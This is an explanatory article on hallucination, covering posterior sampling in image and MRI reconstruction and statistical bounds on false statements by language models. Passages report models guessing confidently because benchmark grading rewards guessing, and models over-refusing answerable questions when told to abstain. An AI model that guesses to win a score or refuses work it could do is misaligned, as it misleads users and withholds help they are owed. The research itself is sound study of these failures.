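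PULSE starts from a random point and searches only the region where the generator's typical faces lie, rather than finding the posterior peak, so the earlier calculation shows a tendency and does not reconstruct what happened to Obama's picture. *Instance-Optimal Compressed Sensing via Posterior Sampling* (Jalal, Karmalkar and colleagues, 2021) provides a cleaner comparison, in which a generative model filled in the hair and background removed from celebrity portraits. Choosing the peak gave the same washed-out picture every time, while posterior samples varied. The most probable image can look unnatural because real images contain many individually unlikely details, which the peak leaves out, just as the most probable reading of a page of 100 smudges reads every smudge as a 3.

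### When a random draw is nearly as good as any answer

A random draw from the posterior is wrong more often than the most probable answer, but the gap shrinks as the evidence improves. If the posterior is 99% to 1%, the most probable answer is wrong 1% of the time and a random draw is wrong just under 2% of the time. A random draw is never wrong more than twice as often as the most probable answer.

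A similar argument works for distances. Suppose another method's answer is within a distance η of the true image 95% of the time. Given the measurement, a posterior draw has the same distribution as the true image, so the draw is also within η of that answer 95% of the time. Both are within η of the answer at least 90% of the time, which puts the draw within 2η of the true image. So if the prior is exactly right, no method can beat posterior sampling by much more than a factor of two in both distance and failure rate.

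The main theorem of Jalal and colleagues removes that last condition for one kind of measurement. In compressed sensing, one tries to recover an image from far fewer measurements than it has pixels. The theorem assumes that each measurement is a weighted sum of all the pixels, with weights drawn independently from a bell curve, plus random noise. The number of measurements needed depends on how varied the images are. Jalal and colleagues quantify this variety with the approximate covering number, which is the smallest number of balls of radius η that together contain 99% of the probability in the distribution of real images. Here η is the error one is willing to tolerate.

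The theorem shows that if the number of measurements is at least a constant times the logarithm of the covering number, a posterior draw lies within a constant multiple of η plus the noise level of the true image, with a probability of about 97%. It also shows that, for images of bounded size, any other method needs about as many measurements, apart from constants and a logarithmic factor, even with a different choice of weights. The number of measurements posterior sampling needs is therefore near-optimal. For one bell-shaped distribution whose widths in successive directions are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, the required number grows as 1/η², so halving the tolerated error takes about four times as many measurements, however many pixels the image has.

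The prior used for sampling can differ from the true one if the two are close in Wasserstein distance, the average distance one would have to move probability to turn one distribution into the other. For a failure rate of about 2%, the general version of the theorem allows a Wasserstein distance of up to 1% of the noise level. This requirement is more forgiving than a small KL divergence. A prior that gives zero probability to every real image has an infinite KL divergence from the truth, but its Wasserstein distance is small if it gives probability to images almost identical to the real ones.

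The proof starts with images that form two distant clusters. Random weighted sums keep distant images apart, so the measurements from one cluster hardly overlap with those from the other. The chance of drawing an image from the wrong cluster is at most the size of the overlap, which shrinks exponentially with the number of measurements. For the smudge, the overlap is complete, because a 3 and an 8 produce it equally often. Blurring a photograph or masking part of a face doesn't mix all the pixels at random, so the theorem doesn't cover sharpening or filling in ordinary photographs.

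The 97% is also an average over images, so a group that makes up 1% of the images could come out wrong every time without contradicting the theorem.

The theorem also assumes that one can sample from the posterior that follows from the learned prior, which is difficult for images. Jalal and colleagues used Langevin dynamics, a procedure that repeatedly nudges an image towards higher posterior probability and adds a little noise. On colour portraits of 256 by 256 pixels, this produced accurate reconstructions that varied more than those obtained by seeking the posterior's peak.

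### How a diffusion model becomes a posterior sampler

To sample from a posterior, a diffusion model must take the measurement into account at every step as it removes noise. Write x_t for the noisy image at step t, x_0 for the clean image it will become and y for the measurement. The score of a distribution is the gradient of its log probability, which is the direction in which to change an image so that its probability rises fastest. Taking the logarithm and then the gradient of Bayes' rule gives

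∇ log p(x_t | y) = ∇ log p(x_t) + ∇ log p(y | x_t)

The probability of the measurement drops out because it doesn't depend on x_t. The first term on the right is the prior score, which a network trained to predict the noise in an image already supplies. The second is the likelihood score, which pushes the noisy image towards clean images that fit the measurement. The same trained model can therefore deblur images, fill in gaps or reconstruct scans, and only the second term has to change.

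The second term is the difficult one because the measurement came from a clean image and x_t is noisy. Many clean images could lie behind the noise, and the correct likelihood averages over all of them:

p(y | x_t) = ∫ p(y | x_0) p(x_0 | x_t) dx_0

Estimating this integral directly would mean running the rest of the denoising process many times at every step. Burns and Fridovich-Keil (2026) say in *When, why, and how do diffusion posterior samplers fail?* that this takes too much computation for images. Practical samplers instead replace the distribution of possible clean images with something simpler.

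The simplest replacement is a single image, the average of all the clean images that could lie behind x_t. A result known as Tweedie's formula gives this average from the prior score:

average of x_0 = [x_t + (1 − a) × prior score] ÷ √a

where a falls from 1 for a clean image to 0 for pure noise. Chung and colleagues introduced this method in 2023 under the name diffusion posterior sampling, or DPS. Two others, ΠGDM and TMPD, use a bell curve around the same average. ΠGDM fixes the width of the curve in advance for each step, and TMPD calculates it from the model. The bell-curve formulas need linear measurements and bell-shaped noise, while DPS accepts any forward model.

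When an image halfway through denoising could still become a 3 or an 8, the average in these methods is again a blend with a grey strip. DPS tests whether that blend fits the measurement, although the final image will never be a blend.

We can calculate the effect when the "image" is one number. Suppose the number is −1 or +1, with equal probability, and an instrument with a typical error of 0.1 reads 1.0. Under the true posterior, the number is almost certainly +1. Let w be the probability, given x_t alone, that the clean number is +1. The exact likelihood is proportional to w, so its score is the rate at which w changes with x_t, multiplied by 1/w. The table gives the multiplier on that rate for the exact score, for DPS, and for a bell curve with a fixed width of 1.

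| Probability of +1, judging from x_t | Exact | DPS | Fixed bell curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 200 | 2.0 |
| 10% | 10 | 360 | 3.6 |
| 1% | 100 | 396 | 3.9 |

At 50%, DPS pushes towards the measurement a hundred times too hard. The bell curve's push is correct at 50%, but it becomes far too weak if random noise moves the number towards −1. At 1%, it has only about a twenty-fifth of the correct strength. The prior score then outweighs it and can move the number all the way to −1, which the instrument has ruled out.

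In practice, DPS users replace the factor that depends on the instrument's noise with a strength they tune by hand for each problem. This weakens the push toward the measurement, but the balance between prior and measurement no longer comes from Bayes' rule.

### Errors that belong to the sampler

A diffusion sampler may invent details because of a badly learned prior, an ambiguous measurement or the approximate likelihood score. Burns and Fridovich-Keil isolated the effect of the approximate likelihood score. They eliminated training error by choosing simple priors whose scores have exact formulas. In one group of tests, the prior had several peaks, but the measurements were linear and precise enough to leave only one in the posterior. Any sample away from that peak was therefore a sampler error.

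They also needed the correct distribution at every intermediate step, but usually only the finished images are available. So they replaced the prior with a finite set of examples drawn from it. The posterior at any noise level is then a mixture of bell curves, one for each example, weighted by how well the example fits the measurement. The formula works for any forward model and approaches the true posterior as the number of examples grows, but it needs more examples near the end of the process, when little noise remains.

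Both bell-curve methods produced samples at peaks of the prior that conflicted with the measurement. Burns and Fridovich-Keil attribute this to the methods overestimating the spread of the posterior, which sends some samples into regions where the prior score dominates and the measurement has almost no effect. DPS ended with roughly the right average, but its average was wrong at intermediate steps and its spread was wrong throughout. These methods can therefore struggle even when the measurement is linear and the posterior has a single peak, contrary to common belief.

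DPS is the only one of the three methods that applies to nonlinear measurements, and it did worse on them than on linear ones. It missed some peaks of the posterior, gave others the wrong weight and sampled from peaks that the posterior doesn't have. Tuning the strength of the measurement term corrected some of these errors. When the term was too strong, the samples sometimes collapsed onto one answer, which in some cases wasn't in the true posterior.

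These tests used simple artificial priors, so they show that the approximation alone can cause hallucination, but not how often it does in real images. Burns and Fridovich-Keil expect the errors to grow when the prior is learned, because the samplers move into regions where the network had little training. Their example is an MRI reconstruction that shows no tumour, although the measurements came from a patient with one. A person would find this error hard to notice because the raw measurements don't look like a picture.

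More exact sampling methods exist but need more computation, and smaller repairs may also help. Jin, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination-Aware Diffusion Sampling for Inverse Problems via Robust Prior Updates*, left the measurement step of DPS almost unchanged and modified the step that comes from the prior. Their version moves the image a short way against the direction given by the prior, computes the prior's step from there, and applies that step to the original image. This makes the update less sensitive to small changes.

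They tested it on 1,000 portraits with a square covering about a quarter of each image. Excluding ties, the majority preferred the new version in 91.9% of comparisons when people couldn't see the originals, and in 91.1% when they could. On blurred pictures of general objects, most comparisons were ties. PSNR on the portraits also improved, but this is weak evidence of better posterior sampling, because moving samples towards the blurry average also raises PSNR. The comparisons with the originals are more informative, although the content of the covered square still has to come mainly from the prior.

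### Details that the measurement cannot settle

A perfect sampler would still produce the wrong digit for 42% of the smudges. Iagaru and colleagues study this remaining error without using probabilities, by asking how much realistic images that fit the same measurement can differ.

They define a hallucination as the transfer of a detail. Let x be the true image and d a detail such that x + d is also realistic. A program hallucinates d on x if, for some set of noise patterns, its output is always within a distance η of x + d and at least η from x, and is exactly x + d for at least one of those patterns. The number η is the size of the hallucination. The detail can also be something missing. If the writer wrote an 8 and the program prints a 3, d is the removal of the strip.

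A program is consistent if applying the forward model to its output gives back the measurement to within the permitted noise ε. A consistent program can transfer only details that change the measurement by at most 2ε, because the forward model maps both the true image and the output to within ε of the same measurement. A fabricated structure that would have shown up clearly in the data is therefore a sign of a faulty program, and applying the forward model to the output can detect it.

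The other quantity they need is the diameter of the feasible set, the distance between its two most different images. Any answer is at least half a diameter from one of those images, because otherwise the two would be less than a diameter apart. An answer that is realistic and consistent belongs to the feasible set, so it is never more than one diameter from the truth. For the strip, the diameter is 1, so the worst error is at least 0.5 whatever the program does. Only a mid-grey strip, which isn't realistic, achieves 0.5.

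Iagaru and colleagues prove that if a realistic, consistent program's answers to one measurement all lie within η of each other, and η is less than half the diameter, the program must hallucinate a detail of size η on some feasible image. A program that gives a single answer always meets the closeness condition, so the result applies to it regardless of its design or training. A second version applies to programs whose output hardly changes when the noise changes. Developers often add noise during training to make a network stable, but this result implies that such training does not protect against hallucination.

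The theorem guarantees that some feasible image will be reconstructed wrongly, but it doesn't give the frequency of these errors. If a smudge could be a 3 or an 8, someone who prints a 3 every time hallucinates on every 8. That matters if 8s make up 30% of the smudges, but hardly at all if they make up one in a million. The posterior gives this frequency, and the diameter gives the size of the error. A program that returns several random draws can avoid the guaranteed error because its answers include both digits, but a user who looks at only one draw may still see the wrong digit.

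To test the connection, Iagaru and colleagues trained three copies of one network to sharpen shrunken handwritten digits, using no noise for the first, noise of size 0.3 for the second and 0.6 for the third. They removed every 1, 3 and 4 from the training images. The network trained without noise restored the first 100 test digits almost perfectly, including the 1s, 3s and 4s. The networks trained with noise hallucinated, and the one trained with more noise did so more often and more severely. That network turned a 4 into a 9, and gave a 9 again for 50 noisy pictures close to the measurement of that 9. The missing digits probably contributed to this error, but they can't fully explain it, because the network trained without noise restored 4s without having trained on any.

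They then looked for medically important details that a fast MRI scan cannot detect. An MRI scanner records an image's spatial frequencies, and a fast scan skips many of them. They took a brain image and added only the part of a cyst that lay in the skipped frequencies. The result still looked like a realistic brain with a cyst, but a simulated scan at eight times the normal speed gave almost the same data as a scan of the original image. A standard reconstruction network produced an image without a cyst from either scan. Much of a larger mass did show up in the recorded frequencies, so a program could not invent that mass in full and remain consistent with the data.

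Satellite images gave the same mixture of results. No program could determine from images with 10-metre pixels whether certain buildings were in good repair, but removing a group of houses altogether left a visible trace. The diameter can therefore be small for one detail and large for another in the same picture, so it can also be used to check whether to trust a reconstruction.

The errors were mostly of the size the theory predicts. Across 1,686 pairs of brain images that differed in the shape of the central ventricle, the network's worst error was usually more than half the diameter, but of the same order of magnitude. On small patches of the satellite images, a diffusion model's error came close to half the diameter. Iagaru and colleagues take this as a sign that the model was giving answers near the middle of the feasible set, like the grey strip, instead of sharp ones.

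### Artifacts in hospital scans

Iagaru and colleagues also cite a finding from hospital practice that new artifacts appeared in 84.8% of accelerated MRI sequences (a sequence is one series of images within an examination). The figure comes from *Deep Resolve Boost in 2D MRI for Neuroradiology*, by Hakim, Rohner and colleagues, in the *American Journal of Neuroradiology*. Hakim and colleagues compared standard brain scans with faster ones reconstructed by Deep Resolve Boost, a commercial deep-learning program.

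In the passage that Iagaru and colleagues quote, 94.5% of the fast scans had good or fair image quality, and 95.7% looked at least as good as the standard scans. But anatomical detail was worse in important regions such as the hippocampus and brainstem, and existing artifacts were more pronounced in 27.3% of the sequences. The high quality ratings are compatible with the 84.8% because an image can look cleaner and still contain structures that aren't in the patient.

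Many of the artifacts counted in the 84.8% figure would not mislead a radiologist, so it isn't the share of sequences that showed a false disease. The fast scans collected less data and used different software, and either change could have introduced an artifact, so we can't tell from the figure how many artifacts came from ambiguous measurements and how many from faulty software.

Better-looking images also did not improve diagnosis in *Deep-learning reconstruction for noncontrast head computed tomography*, a study of CT scans from patients with suspected stroke. On a scale where 4 meant the current standard, readers gave the contrast between grey and white matter an average score of 4.07 with deep-learning reconstruction and 3.34 with the older method. Diagnostic performance was no better, and neuroradiologists reported more false positives in the control group. The paper links these to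 invented structures, which is plausible, but a count of false positives can't establish the link.

A better sampler can remove errors like those Burns and Fridovich-Keil found, because in their tests the measurement and the prior already contained the right answer. But it can't recover the cyst, because the fast scan recorded almost nothing that distinguishes a brain with the cyst from one without it. Iagaru and colleagues conclude that avoiding such errors requires changing the problem itself to make the feasible set smaller, for example by recording more frequencies or reducing the noise. Hakim and colleagues illustrate this with two patients whose fast scans showed bright spots in the temporal lobes that could be mistaken for disease. Other sequences from the same examinations, including high-resolution 3D images, confirmed that neither patient had a lesion there.

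## Plausible but false statements in language models

Language models usually answer with a random draw, so when many answers are about equally probable, nearly every draw is false. Suppose someone asks for the birthday of a stranger whom the training text never mentions. Every date is about equally probable, so a randomly drawn date looks plausible but has about a 364 in 365 chance of being wrong. Choosing the most probable answer reduced the errors for the smudged digit, but it doesn't help here because no date is much more probable than the rest. The model can reliably avoid a false answer only by not naming a date.

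In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of the paper's first author, Adam Tauman Kalai, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong, since Kalai's birthday is in autumn.

### How often the next fact is new

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, calculated how often a model that predicts text well must produce plausible but false statements. They considered arbitrary facts, which nobody could infer from other facts, such as that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria for lunch last Tuesday. A phone keyboard that suggests "sandwich" after "tuna" is useful, but a program that made up whole sentences like this one would almost always write false ones. Sums and other facts that follow from rules are different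 because a model can learn the rules.

The calculation starts with the missing mass, which is the probability that the next statement from the same source contains a fact that is absent from the training data. Nobody can observe this directly, but a method that Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953 estimates it as

number of facts that occur exactly once ÷ number of statements

To see why this works, we can pretend that a randomly chosen statement from the training data arrived last. Its fact was new on arrival only if it appears nowhere else in the data. So the chance that the last statement's fact was new is the share of statements whose fact appears only once, and the next statement should be about as likely to contain a new fact.

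The denominator of the missing-mass estimate counts statements, including repetitions. Suppose the training data contain 100 million statements of someone's birthday. Of these, 20 million concern people whose birthday appears only once, and the other 80 million concern 4 million better-known people. Then 83% of the people appear once, but the estimated missing mass is 20%.

### From new facts to false statements

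Kalai and Vempala studied a setting favourable to the model, in which every training document is true and contains at most one arbitrary fact, and the world doesn't change. Their result therefore doesn't cover errors that come from repeating falsehoods people believe. They also assumed that false statements far outnumber true ones, and that the training data don't make any unseen statement more probable than another.

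The remaining premise is that the model is calibrated as a predictor of text. If the model produces each statement in a group with the same probability, those statements must, on average, occur with that probability in natural text. Kalai and Vempala apply calibration to facts instead of individual words because the same fact can be worded in many ways.

In the birthday example, 20% of new statements concern people whom the training data don't mention. A calibrated model that has learned the other birthdays must also give about 20% of its probability to statements about new people. It can't tell which of these are true, and most of the possible ones are false, so nearly all of the 20% goes to falsehoods. With a probability of at least 99%, the precise bound is

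hallucination rate ≥ single-occurrence rate − miscalibration − 300 × (facts ÷ possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

Here n is the number of training documents, and miscalibration is the share of the model's probability that would have to move to make the model calibrated. The third term allows for unseen statements that happen to be true, and the last term allows for error in the estimate of the missing mass.

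A birthday has 364 possible wrong dates and one right one, so the third term is 300/364, or 82 percentage points. This is more than the 20% we started with, so the bound is uninformative for birthdays at this level of confidence. It is useful for lunches or citations, where plausible falsehoods can outnumber facts by many millions to one. If half of all posts about people's lunches report a fact that appears only once, a calibrated model should make up about half of the lunches it describes.

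The bound on how often a model hallucinates also depends on the assumption about unseen statements. Kalai and Vempala note that a model could learn the habits of people who eat the same lunch every day, and so hallucinate less. *Innovation* (2026), a theoretical follow-up, separates the claim that a calibrated model must sometimes hallucinate from the claim about how often it must. If some unseen facts may be much more probable than others, the correction to the bound grows with the size of the training data until the bound no longer rules out any hallucination rate.

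### Generating statements and recognising valid ones

Kalai and colleagues reached a bound that does work for birthdays, and that also covers prompts and the answer "I don't know". They compared generating valid statements with recognising them. Divide all plausible statements into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors, and write |V| and |E| for the number in each. In the recognition task, half of the examples come from the training distribution and half are errors picked uniformly at random from E. Any language model can do this task by accepting a statement if it gives it a probability above 1/|E|. They prove that

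generation error rate ≥ 2 × recognition error rate − |V|/|E| − δ

where δ measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability of the accepted statements under the model and their total probability in the training distribution.

The proof deals separately with errors that the model accepts and valid statements that it rejects. Each accepted error makes up 1/(2|E|) of the recognition task, but the model generates it with a probability above 1/|E|, more than twice as much. If the model rejects valid statements that make up 20% of the training distribution, and δ is zero, then at least 20% of the model's probability must lie on statements that it rejects. Each rejected statement has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so the valid ones account for no more than |V|/|E|, and the rest of the probability on rejected statements must lie on errors.

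A model can do no better than chance at recognizing whether a birthday is correct if that birthday was absent from its training data. Nothing in the data depends on the true date, so the date could just as well have been drawn at random after training. The recognition error for unseen people is therefore one half. They add half the missing mass to the overall recognition error, and doubling that gives the whole missing mass.

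Training on log loss should make δ small. If δ isn't zero, the model could lower its loss by multiplying the probabilities of all accepted statements by the same suitable number, then rescaling all probabilities to sum to 1. A network flexible enough to make this adjustment should therefore make it during training. A small δ is a weak form of calibration, because a model that gave every statement the same probability would also have a δ of zero.

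For arbitrary facts with one correct answer per question, the bound becomes, again with a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

The singleton rate is the number of questions answered exactly once in the training data, divided by the number of training examples N. |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for birthdays. The 2 counts the two valid replies, the true date and "I don't know". The table shows the result for a singleton rate of 20% and a δ of zero.

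| | 1 million examples | 100 million examples |
|---|---|---|
| Singleton rate | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| Correction for valid replies | −0.5 points | −0.5 points |
| Correction for sampling error | −11.8 points | −1.5 points |
| Minimum error rate | 7.7% | 18.0% |

Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated model that nearly reaches the minimum. It memorises every birthday in the training data and picks a random date for everyone else, so with 100 million examples its error rate is about 20%. That rate is an average over questions, weighted by how often each occurs in the training data. Someone who asks only about people missing from the data would get a wrong date more than 99% of the time.

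*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (Miao and Kearns, 2025) tested how hallucination varies with the single-occurrence rate and miscalibration. Kalai and colleagues consider the results largely supportive. But the strength of each effect varied considerably with the kind of model, its capacity and the data, so one can't use the formula to predict a particular model's error rate.

### False statements that the single-occurrence argument doesn't explain

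Invented references, such as the economics articles that Johnston's father tried to track down, are among the best-known hallucinations. Yet most real articles appear many times, in other articles' bibliographies, on their authors' web pages and in library indexes, so their singleton rate should be low and the bound on the error rate close to zero. Kalai and Vempala therefore conclude that it is not statistically necessary for a model to invent references. A likely cause is that the network stores titles less reliably than a database would.

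A model can also be unsuited to the task, whatever its training data. Kalai and colleagues illustrate this with models from the 1980s that predicted each word from the previous two. Such a model has no basis for choosing between "her mind" and "his mind" after "was completely out of", because the "she" or "he" is more than two words back. If the two endings are equally common, the model is wrong at least half the time.

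A more recent example is counting letters. When asked in ten trials how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered either two or three, although the word contains one. The model receives the word as four tokens, D, EEP, SEE and K, which makes individual letters hard to count. DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before answering, spelled out the word and counted correctly.

### Models that may say "I don't know"

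A model that answers every question with "I don't know" never makes a false statement, and the bound allows this because its δ is very large. A more useful model would give every birthday it had learned and say "I don't know" for everyone else. If people in the training data always answer birthday questions with a date, this model's δ is 20 percentage points, because all of its probability lies on replies it accepts, but those replies make up only 80% of the training data. The 20 points cancel the singleton rate in the bound, so the model's error rate can be zero.

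Training on log loss discourages a model from saying "I don't know", even when that is the honest answer. Suppose a model gives "I don't know" a probability of 99% for unseen people and divides the remaining 1% among the dates. When the text gives a date, the loss is log₂ 100 (about 6.6) bits higher than if the model had divided all its probability among the dates. Unseen people account for 20% of the statements, so the average loss rises by 1.3 bits per statement.

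Adding examples of "I don't know" to the training data doesn't eliminate plausible false statements. In Kalai and colleagues' analysis, a calibrated model outputs "I don't know" as often as people write it in reply to the same question. But people write it when they don't know the answer themselves, which has little to do with whether the answer was in the model's training data. For example, obituary writers know the date of birth, so a model that imitates obituaries will give a date even if the correct one wasn't in its training data.

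Kalai and colleagues reject the claim that all language models must hallucinate. A program that looked up answers in a fixed database, did sums with a calculator and otherwise said "I don't know" would not hallucinate. Their bound applies to base models, which have only been trained to predict text. In post-training, developers then reward these models for helpful or correct answers and can teach them to abstain.

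Both papers reprint OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. The base model's probabilities matched its accuracy well, but they matched less well after reinforcement learning (training on rewards). Kalai and Vempala take this as an example of post-training that reduces hallucination but worsens calibration. However, the measurements cover only one model from 2023, and choosing among four given answers is different from writing text. Overconfidence can also worsen a model's calibration without making it more truthful.

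"Calibration" can describe a model's predictions of text or the claims it makes. A model that outputs "I don't know" where an obituary would give a date is badly calibrated as a predictor of obituaries. Its claims are still well calibrated if 90% of the dates it gives with 90% confidence are correct. Avoiding falsehoods therefore conflicts with imitating text, but not with reporting confidence accurately.

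Telling a model to abstain can reduce false answers, but it can also stop the model from giving correct ones. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) tested three older OpenAI models on 50 questions, counting a hallucination whenever a model answered a question it should have declined. With an instruction to abstain when the evidence was missing, the hallucination rate was 0% for GPT-4o and 6% for GPT-3.5-turbo. But GPT-4o also declined 10% of the questions it could have answered.

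### How grading rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations persist after post-training partly because of how developers grade models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model doesn't know someone's birthday, guessing a random date earns an average of 1/365 of a point, while abstaining earns nothing. Any guess with some chance of being right has the same advantage, so a model that always guesses outscores an otherwise identical one that admits uncertainty. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined grade this way. The tenth, WildBench, gives some credit for abstaining, but possibly less than for a fair answer containing falsehoods.

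They propose deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer and telling the model so in the question. If the model's chance of being right is p, its expected score from answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score for answering is above zero only if p, the probability that the answer is right, is greater than the threshold t. With a threshold of 75%, for example, a wrong answer loses 3 points, and answering improves the model's expected score only if the model is more than 75% likely to be right.

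Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, 2026) tested the idea on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. They applied a simple safeguard to four models, in which each model answered twice and abstained if it judged that its answers disagreed. The table compares accuracy on the plain questions with the score when the questions stated a 1-point penalty for wrong answers.

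| Model | Accuracy without safeguard | Accuracy with safeguard | Penalised score without safeguard | Penalised score with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The safeguard lowered every model's accuracy but raised every penalised score, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. Most of this reversal comes from the penalty itself, because the safeguard also raised scores when the researchers deducted points without telling the models. Telling the models about the penalty had a separate effect, raising GPT-5's score without the safeguard from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. The models abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but not enough. Without the safeguard, all four scored below zero at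 penalties of 3 and 9 points, so they would have done better by declining every question.

This experiment shows which methods a scoring rule favours, but not how much of the guessing in today's models results from benchmark scores. Developers don't always choose the model with the higher accuracy. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though its accuracy on SimpleQA was slightly lower than that of OpenAI's o4-mini. GPT-5-mini abstained often and made far fewer errors, while o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than three quarters wrong. Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that real users seldom state a penalty for errors, so a model that behaves well when told the penalty may still guess in ordinary use.

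### Search and longer reasoning

A search tool can supply the missing evidence. If it finds the stranger's obituary, the posterior narrows from 365 dates to one, and the single-occurrence argument no longer applies because the model doesn't need to have learned the date. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* reports that search tools improved factual accuracy in Google's tests. But if the search finds nothing, the model must again choose between guessing and abstaining, and the usual grading still favours guessing.

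When a model uses search, its answer also depends on whether it reports its sources correctly. Kalai and Vempala note that models add invented facts even when told to use only a given document. There is no statistical reason for this, since a program could compare the answer with the document and remove anything the document doesn't support. These errors should be easier to eliminate than false birthdays.

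Longer reasoning helps when the answer follows from information the model already has, as in counting letters. It can't produce a birthday that isn't in the training data and can't be deduced from it. All four models in the SimpleQA experiment were reasoning models, and the published scores imply that they answered between 28% and 47% of the plain questions incorrectly. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, its summary of the 2025 paper, argues that accuracy will never reach 100% because some questions will remain unanswerable with any amount of search or reasoning.

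### Error rates in late 2026

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark of difficult factual questions from fields such as law, health and software engineering. It has three measures:

- Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly.
- The net score adds a point for a correct answer and deducts one for a wrong answer, on a scale from −100 to 100. Declining to answer costs nothing.
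- The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions that the model didn't answer correctly, including those it declined or answered only partly.

The hallucination rate in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* is the share of the questions a model failed to answer correctly for which it gave a wrong answer instead of declining. It is easy to misread as the share of all answers that are false. On the results page at the start of November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, and a net score (correct minus wrong answers) of 46. It must therefore have answered about 22% of the questions wrongly, which is 69% of those it failed to answer correctly.

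Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%. These figures imply that it answered about 59% of the questions correctly and 5% wrongly, and declined or only partly answered the other 37%. Claude Fable 5.1 ranks first on accuracy, but Gemini 4 Carbon ranks higher if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about half the credit for a right one.

Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, but its net score wasn't among the top three, which means it answered fewer than half of the questions correctly. On an earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis recorded the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. A model that declined every question would have a rate of 0%, so the rate is hard to interpret without the accuracy.

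When Artificial Analysis introduced version 1.1 in October 2026, it removed questions that had become too easy, so these figures overstate how often the models would be wrong about everyday facts. It also compared scores on the public questions with scores on private ones, since a model might have seen the public answers in training. Across 86 models, the average net scores differed by only 0.2 points.

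Net scores have risen quickly. When the benchmark appeared in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) found that the leading models scored only slightly above 0, so they gave almost as many wrong answers as right ones. In about April 2026, the highest score Artificial Analysis listed for the same version of the test was 33, for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. GPT-5.5 was then the most accurate model, answering 57% of questions correctly, but its net score of 20 implies that it answered 37% wrongly. By about September, the highest score was 44, for GPT-6 Astra.

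## Why someone who knows the data can foresee an imitator's answers

A benchmark measures a model's error rate on one set of questions. Someone who asks for a novel or a wedding speech needs another way to predict what she will get, even though she often couldn't write it herself. In November 2022, David Johnston argued in *When can a mimic surprise you?* that she can often rely on what she already knows about human writing.

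Johnston's argument concerns mimics, which are models that learn to predict data and then produce output by sampling from their own predictions. A mimic uses the same probabilities to forecast the next book a person will write and to write a book of its own. So if a user's forecast of the next human-written book is close to the mimic's, it is also a good forecast of what the mimic will write. Johnston calls this state synchronisation.

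### A reader who cannot write books

Suppose Johnston's reader has a notebook that lists 200 books, the genre of each, and whether she enjoyed it. She enjoyed 56 of the 80 fantasy novels, or 70%, and 36 of the 120 other books, or 30%. If she and the mimic are synchronised, she should expect to enjoy about 70 of every 100 fantasy novels it writes. If she doesn't specify a genre, she should expect to enjoy about 46 of every 100 books, because two fifths of them will be fantasy.

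The same reasoning explains why vague requests get sensible answers. The requirements people leave unstated are correlated in the data with the ones they state. Someone who asks for a fantasy novel rated 4.8 stars doesn't specify that the characters should keep their names or that the plot should reach an ending. But nearly all human-written novels with that rating meet both requirements, so a mimic that samples from novels fitting the request will nearly always meet them too.

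A mimic doesn't add unstated requirements that lack this correlation. If the reader wants the novel for her eight-year-old son but doesn't say so, and 15% of highly rated fantasy suits a child that age, she has a 15% chance of getting a suitable book. She could have foreseen this too from her knowledge of fantasy novels.

Johnston had high confidence in some simple parts of the argument but gave only 45% credence to its most important claim. This was that developers can fine-tune a mimic towards a chosen feature while its output still roughly matches a person's expectations in other important respects, and that this is a key reason why mimics can handle more complex problems than other designs. (Fine-tuning can also destroy synchronisation, depending on what it rewards.)

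### When two forecasters come to agree

Johnston expects the two forecasts to be close because of a theorem about "merging of opinions", which David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962. In the version given by QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, two forecasters, here a person and a mimic, start with different priors and observe the same endless stream of data. If the person gives zero probability to every event to which the mimic gives zero probability, their forecasts of the whole future converge with probability 1 according to the person. That is, the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event shrinks to zero. If the condition also holds with the roles reversed, the forecasts converge with probability 1 according to the mimic too.

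In a simple example, the coin comes from the box with a 30% coin and a 60% coin, and it is the 60% one. The mimic starts by assigning each coin equal probability, one person is 90% sure that it is the 30% coin, and another is certain that it is.

| Tosses so far | Mimic's forecast of heads | Forecast of the person who is 90% sure | Forecast of the person who is certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 33% | 30% |
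| 20, with 12 heads | 59% | 55% | 30% |
| 50, with 30 heads | 60% | 60% | 30% |

The mimic's odds on the 60% coin are always nine times those of the person who is 90% sure. But 50 tosses multiply both odds by about 15,000, and the factor of nine then hardly affects the forecast. No evidence can move the person who is certain, because that person's prior gives the 60% coin zero probability. *Merging and testing opinions* (2014) proves that this kind of agreement essentially requires the priors to overlap, by constructing events on which forecasters without that overlap must continue to disagree.

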